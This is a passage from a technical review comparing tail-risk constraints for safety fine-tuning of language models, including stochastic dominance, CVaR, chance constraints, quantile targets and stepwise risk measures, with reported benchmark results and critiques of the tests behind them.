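Enforcing dominance on each prompt separately requires a much larger sample and imposes a much stricter condition. RAD draws two responses per prompt in each training step, far too few to estimate that prompt's quantiles. If the reference always gives the same refusal to some prompt, any response with a slightly higher cost violates this condition, even if it is safe.

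Testing each type of harm separately would be a compromise. Safe RLHF has 14 harm categories, so drawing 150,000 samples per category would take 2.1 million samples from each policy, enough to check for harms as rare as one in 10,000. This would catch a policy that became safer about financial crime but more dangerous about self-harm, but it would not catch offsetting changes within a category.

The mix of prompts can greatly change the estimated risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines benchmark results with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to refuse about 8% of the benchmark's self-harm prompts and 30% of its sexual-content prompts, about a fourfold difference. After adjustment for real use, the estimated exposure to risk from the two categories differed by a factor of more than 400.

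HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts after release follow the same distribution as in training, and Jones and colleagues make the same assumption for their forecasts. If that assumption fails, an absolute limit weakens predictably. If no prompt becomes more than 20 times as common as it was in the test, the rate of harm can rise at most 20-fold, so a tested limit of 0.03% becomes 0.6%. Pooled dominance provides no such bound, as the example with two prompts shows.

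Neither calculation covers prompts that were absent from the test, including rewordings of tested prompts, which can carry a very different risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* compared harmful questions with 25 rewordings of each, none designed as an attack. The estimated probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for one of its rewordings.

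## Other constraints that respond to the tail

Most alternatives to dominance control one feature of the cost distribution, such as the share of unsafe responses or the average cost of the worst ones. Policies A, B and D from the earlier examples show how much the choice of feature matters:

| Requirement | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most −10 | pass (−12) | pass (−12) | pass (−12) |
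| At most 10% of responses unsafe | pass (10%) | pass (0%) | fail (20%) |
| CVaR at level 0.9 at most 20, the reference's value | fail (60) | pass (−12) | pass (8) |
| First-order dominance over the reference | fail | fail | pass |

The requirement in the second row is a chance constraint, which counts unsafe responses regardless of how bad they are. A would satisfy it even if its worst response had a cost of a million, while D fails because of a response with a cost of 3. CVaR measures severity but not frequency. D satisfies the CVaR constraint, but so would policy E, whose CVaR is 6 although seven of its ten responses are unsafe. Dominance compares the whole curve, and only D satisfies it.

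A strict enough CVaR limit also caps the share of unsafe responses. If the worst 10% of responses have an average cost of zero or less, then the least costly of them has a cost of zero or less, and so do the other 90%. A CVaR limit of zero at level 0.9 therefore implies that at most 10% of responses are unsafe. Of the three policies, only B meets this limit.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, made CVaR the objective of RLHF instead of a constraint. Their method, RA-RLHF, has no separate cost model. It maximizes the average score of the worst fraction α of responses, where the score is the reward minus the drift penalty. One training step works as follows:

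1. Sample a batch of prompts and one response to each.
2. Score the responses and keep only the lowest-scoring ones.
3. Update the policy with PPO on those responses alone.

Early in training, step 2 keeps the whole batch. The number kept then falls steadily until only a fraction α remains. A policy trained only on its failures from the start would have too few good responses to learn from.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 to finish film reviews positively and to continue online comments without toxicity. On the worst prompts, the non-toxicity score rose from 1.69 with ordinary RLHF to 2.06 with their method on one set of comments, and from 2.56 to 2.83 on another. Both gains are large compared with the variation between three seeds. The sentiment score for film reviews rose from −1.16 to −0.44, but the seeds varied so much that this could be chance.

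These figures are averages over difficult prompts. They show that RA-RLHF performs better on prompts with a hostile opening, but not that it removes the one-in-a-thousand terrible response to an ordinary prompt. Using a single score also means that training treats a low-scoring response the same way whether it is harmful or merely unhelpful.

### A risk level chosen at use

RA-RLHF needs a new model for each α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues instead make α an input to the policy, alongside the prompt. They also replace the sorting in step 2 with a formula that turns CVaR into an optimization problem. For costs, with a as the fraction of responses in the tail, it is:

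CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)₊] / a }

For policy D and the worst 10%, η = −2 gives 13, any η from 3 to 8 gives 8, and η = 20 gives 20. The minimum, 8, is the CVaR, and the η that achieves it marks where the tail begins. Once η is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average, which reinforcement learning can handle. For a score R, where low values are bad, the formula becomes:

CVaR = max over η of { η − E[(η − R)₊] / α }

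Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and a risk level α for each.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy, given α.
3. Predict the cutoff η for each prompt and risk level with a second network.
4. Give each response the value η − (η − R)₊ / α. All responses above the cutoff get η, and those below it lose 1/α points for every point of shortfall.
5. Make high-value responses more probable, and move the predicted cutoff towards the point with a fraction α of the responses below it.

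A disastrous response is therefore penalized much more than a slightly bad one, whereas RAD's bonus depends almost entirely on rank. The method also considers the tail for each prompt separately, so it can respond to a rare bad answer to an easy question. But the objective averages the CVaRs over prompts, so a good tail on one prompt can still offset a bad tail on another.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and five training levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The next table gives results on the Safe RLHF task at two levels not used to train the adjustable model. The scores are costs from a public cost model with the sign reversed, so higher is safer.

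| Model | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF, trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| RA-RLHF, trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF, trained for the level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches models trained for a single risk level, with only about 1% more parameters. However, the most cautious RA-RLHF model also does well in both columns, so being able to adjust α gained almost nothing on this task. The choice of risk level matters when caution makes a model worse in some other way, normally by making it less helpful, and these scores don't measure helpfulness.

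Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α, and note that no field using CVaR seems to have an accepted procedure for choosing it. Researchers working on energy systems typically try values between 0.01 and 0.1. Liu and colleagues also warn that a user could pick a large α to make a model less careful, and they recommend restricting the range of α in areas such as medicine and law.

### Limiting how many examples get worse

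Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a chance constraint to a different problem. Fine-tuning a safe model on new data can undo its safety training, especially if the data contain harmful examples. Their method keeps a set of prompts xᵢ with recorded safe responses yᵢ, and measures how much less probable each response has become since fine-tuning began:

Δᵢ = log π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

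At most a fraction α of the examples may have a Δᵢ above a threshold t. In the main experiments α was 5% and t was 0.1, so at most one safe response in 20 could lose more than about 10% of its original probability.

Because a count of violations has no useful gradient, Entesari and Fazlyab replace each yes-or-no count with a ramp that is never below it:

max(1 + b(Δᵢ − t), 0)

The ramp is never negative, equals 1 at the threshold and keeps rising beyond it. By Markov's inequality, if its average is at most 5%, the share of violations is at most 5% too. The same inequality bounds the tail for RePO's average, whose terms can't be negative either. With b = 10, the value used in the experiments, the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(Δᵢ, 0), and the constraint limits the average positive part of Δᵢ to 0.005.

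The ramp also makes the constraint sensitive to severity. An example with a Δᵢ of 1 counts as much as ten examples at the threshold. Setting η to 0 in the formula for CVaR shows that the worst 5% of examples have an average Δᵢ of at most 0.005 / 0.05, or 0.1, so in training the chance constraint also limits CVaR.

To enforce it, the method corrects the gradient at every step. Let L be the fine-tuning loss and g the average ramp minus α, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. The update direction is:

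−∇L − λ∇g, where λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L)₊ / ‖∇g‖²

If ordinary fine-tuning would stay within the limit, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise the method subtracts just enough of the constraint's gradient that, with κ set to one over the learning rate, each step should end with g at or below zero, to a first approximation. The method computes λ from the current batch alone, so λ doesn't lag behind as Safe RLHF's multiplier does. Noise in the batch can still push the model past the limit, and each step takes about twice as long.

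Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. This table shows the percentage of 700 harmful prompts that received a harmful response, and accuracy on the task, grade-school mathematics. The reference is the original model after a round of training on safe responses.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: reference | Harmful: ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful: chance constraint | Accuracy: ordinary / constrained |
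|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 63.3 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 30.0 / 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 35.5 / 26.8 |

The constraint worked as intended, keeping harm close to the reference's level despite the poisoned data. But for two of the three models, the training meant to make the reference safer had made it more harmful than the original model, and the constraint preserved that increase. A stochastic dominance constraint has the same weakness when its reference is harmful.

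The upper-tail results are less favorable. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the 90th percentile of the estimated probability of harm was 0.78 for the reference and between 0.82 and 0.86 after constrained fine-tuning, depending on the task. Two of the seven rival defenses kept it lower. None of the seven combined the same gradient correction with a limit on average degradation, so the results don't show how much the tail-sensitive constraint contributed.

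Comparing example by example avoids the offsetting between prompts that pooled dominance allows. In the earlier case with two prompts, this test would count half the examples as worse. However, Entesari and Fazlyab's Δᵢ tracks only the probability of one recorded text. That text is usually a tiny part of what the model might write, so harmful responses could become more common while Δᵢ barely changes. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest scoring the model's own responses as a next step.

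### Quantile targets

A chance constraint limits the share of responses whose cost exceeds a fixed threshold, while a quantile target limits the cost at a fixed quantile. If a response is unsafe when its cost is above 0, then "at most 10% unsafe" is the same requirement as Q(0.9) ≤ 0, where Q(0.9) is the 90th percentile of cost.

*Beyond Expectations: Quantile-Guided Alignment for Risk-Calibrated Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets users request improvements at any quantile of one or more rewards. Training enforces these targets by changing the reward. In tests on conversation and code generation, quality improved at the targeted tails while overall performance held up.

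Many targets, each set at the reference's own quantile, would approximate first-order dominance, but only up to the highest target. For example, policy A beats the reference at the median and at the 90% quantile, so only a target above 90% would detect its response with a cost of 60. However, each target could have its own multiplier, which would avoid the problem with the missing density in RAD's gradient.

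### Risk at every token

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, so *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token instead of once to the finished response. The value of a partial response is the CVaR or entropic risk of the values possible after the next token. This nested risk measure can be far more conservative than one applied only to the finished response.

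Suppose a response involves two independent choices, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, and costs 10 if both go wrong and 0 otherwise. Only 1% of responses cost 10, so the worst 10% cost 1 on average. The nested calculation works backward from the second choice. After a bad first choice, the worst 10% of continuations cost 10. Bad first choices are the worst 10% of first choices, so the nested CVaR is also 10.

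The caution of a nested CVaR can steer a model away from a dangerous line of text early on. It also makes the final number hard to interpret, because a value of 10 doesn't correspond to any fixed share of responses.

Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA) first trains the policy for helpfulness on pairs of responses and then retrains it for safety, with a term in the loss for the risk of drifting at each token. The theory includes a limit on cost, but the practical version doesn't enforce one. It trains the second model with a fixed, deliberately large weight on safety, then averages the parameters of the two models in a ratio the developer chooses.

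Zhang and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and compared RSA with the released Safe RLHF models, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. RSA balanced helpfulness and safety better, but the safety test had only 83 prompts. Even if a model answered all 83 safely, its failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 3.6% by the rule of three, so the test can't support the paper's claim that RSA suppresses rare harm.

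A further test used R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 records of multi-turn interactions, some of them unsafe. On the injection-attack subset, the CVaR version of RSA had 81% recall and 49% specificity, compared with 83% and 23% for SACPO, a similar two-step method without a risk measure. Fewer false alarms are useful, but R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes danger in a record, which is a different skill from avoiding harm in its own responses.

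### Distance from a safe distribution

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also compares whole distributions, but the developer specifies the reference distribution. It is a general safe reinforcement learning method, tested on simulated robots. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1. The reference specifies what share of episodes should have zero cost, what share may reach the limit, and how the rest should be spread in between.

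The comparison between those two ends relies on a property of smooth densities. If p is the reference density, then for every suitable function f:

E[f(C) · (log p)′(C) + f′(C)] = 0 when C is drawn from p

The kernelized Stein discrepancy compares a policy's costs with a target distribution p. It uses functions whose average is zero when the costs follow p and generally nonzero otherwise, and it equals the largest average over a chosen family of these functions. Computing it requires only cost samples from the policy and the slope of log p, so there is no need to estimate the density of the policy's costs or fit a curve to a few extreme costs.

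SteinGate adds a multiple of this distance to the reference's risk. The next update improves reward if the total is within a budget, and otherwise only reduces cost.

Unlike dominance, a distance can also penalize improvement. Between the two ends, a policy whose costs are far below the reference's can count as a large deviation. At the ends, the penalty is one-sided, so a policy is never penalized for having fewer violations than the reference. The cap also makes an episode just over the limit count the same as a catastrophe.

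Chemingui and colleagues built SteinGate on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits average cost, so they could compare the two directly. On a navigation task called PointGoal, 98.7% of SteinGate's episodes late in training stayed within the limit, compared with 25.8% of CPO's. SteinGate's average reward in those episodes was about half of CPO's (9.8 compared with 19.2). On PointCircle, 99.2% of SteinGate's episodes and 77.5% of CPO's stayed within the limit, with almost equal rewards. Part of the gap arose because CPO exceeded its own limit for long stretches of training.

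### Risk in preference games

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* builds on Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy without a reward score. A preference model estimates how likely one response is to beat another, and the policy learns by playing against itself. A response's value is normally its average chance of winning, but the paper replaces this average with a risk measure over the opponent's responses.

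For example, one response might have a 60% chance of winning against each opponent, while another has a 75% chance against each of four-fifths of them and no chance against the rest. Both average 60%, but against the fifth of opponents where each response does worst, the first still has a 60% chance and the second has none.

The paper proves that training one policy is enough for convex risk measures, because adding a constant to every outcome shifts the measured risk by the same constant. Without this property, a nonlinear risk measure could require a different policy for each side of the game. In the paper's experiments, risk-sensitive policies won more comparisons on safety without a significant drop in general preference. But the tail in this method consists of lost comparisons, and a response can lose badly because it is dull. Controlling these losses therefore limits harm only as far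 as the preference model penalizes harm.

### Dominance compared with the alternatives

| Method | What it controls | What the developer or user sets | How it trains | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF | Average of the worst scores | Risk level | PPO on the worst responses | Sentiment and toxicity on hard prompts |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | Average of the worst scores per prompt | Risk level, at use | Policy gradient with a learned cutoff | Tail scores |
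| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | Share of examples that get worse | Threshold and share | Corrected gradient | Harm after poisoned fine-tuning |
| Quantile-Guided Alignment | Chosen quantiles | Quantiles and targets | Modified reward | Conversation and code |
| RSA | Risk at each token | Risk measure and mixing ratio | Preference pairs in two stages | 83 adversarial prompts, recognition of risk |
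| SteinGate | Distance from a safe distribution | Distribution and budget | Switching between reward and cost | Simulated robots |
| Preference games | Tail of win probabilities | Risk measure and its strength | Self-play | Win rates |
| RAD | Weighted improvement on the reference | Reference, weights and margin | REINFORCE with a bonus | Share of safe responses, tail cost, HarmBench |

The main argument for dominance is that it covers every risk level and threshold at once, so the user doesn't have to choose one. This helps because there is no accepted way to choose the risk level α, and a poor choice leaves part of the distribution uncontrolled. RAD loses much of this advantage because its user still has to choose a weight function and its constraint doesn't enforce dominance.

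The main argument against first-order dominance is that it is too strict. It rejects B, the safest of the three policies, which second-order dominance would accept. Both orderings also depend on a reference, and the Llama result shows how badly a reference can turn out. A chance constraint or a CVaR limit can be absolute and need no reference. A chance constraint on a clearly defined severe harm is also the easiest requirement to verify, because people can label a sample of responses and count the harmful ones.

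No published study appears to compare dominance directly with these methods on language models. Chittepu and colleagues tested RAD only against Safe RLHF and the supervised fine-tuned model. The closest substitute is RAD's CVaR-weighted version, but it doesn't limit CVaR itself. A fair comparison would keep the language model, cost model and learning algorithm the same, change only the constraint, and compare the tails of equally helpful policies.
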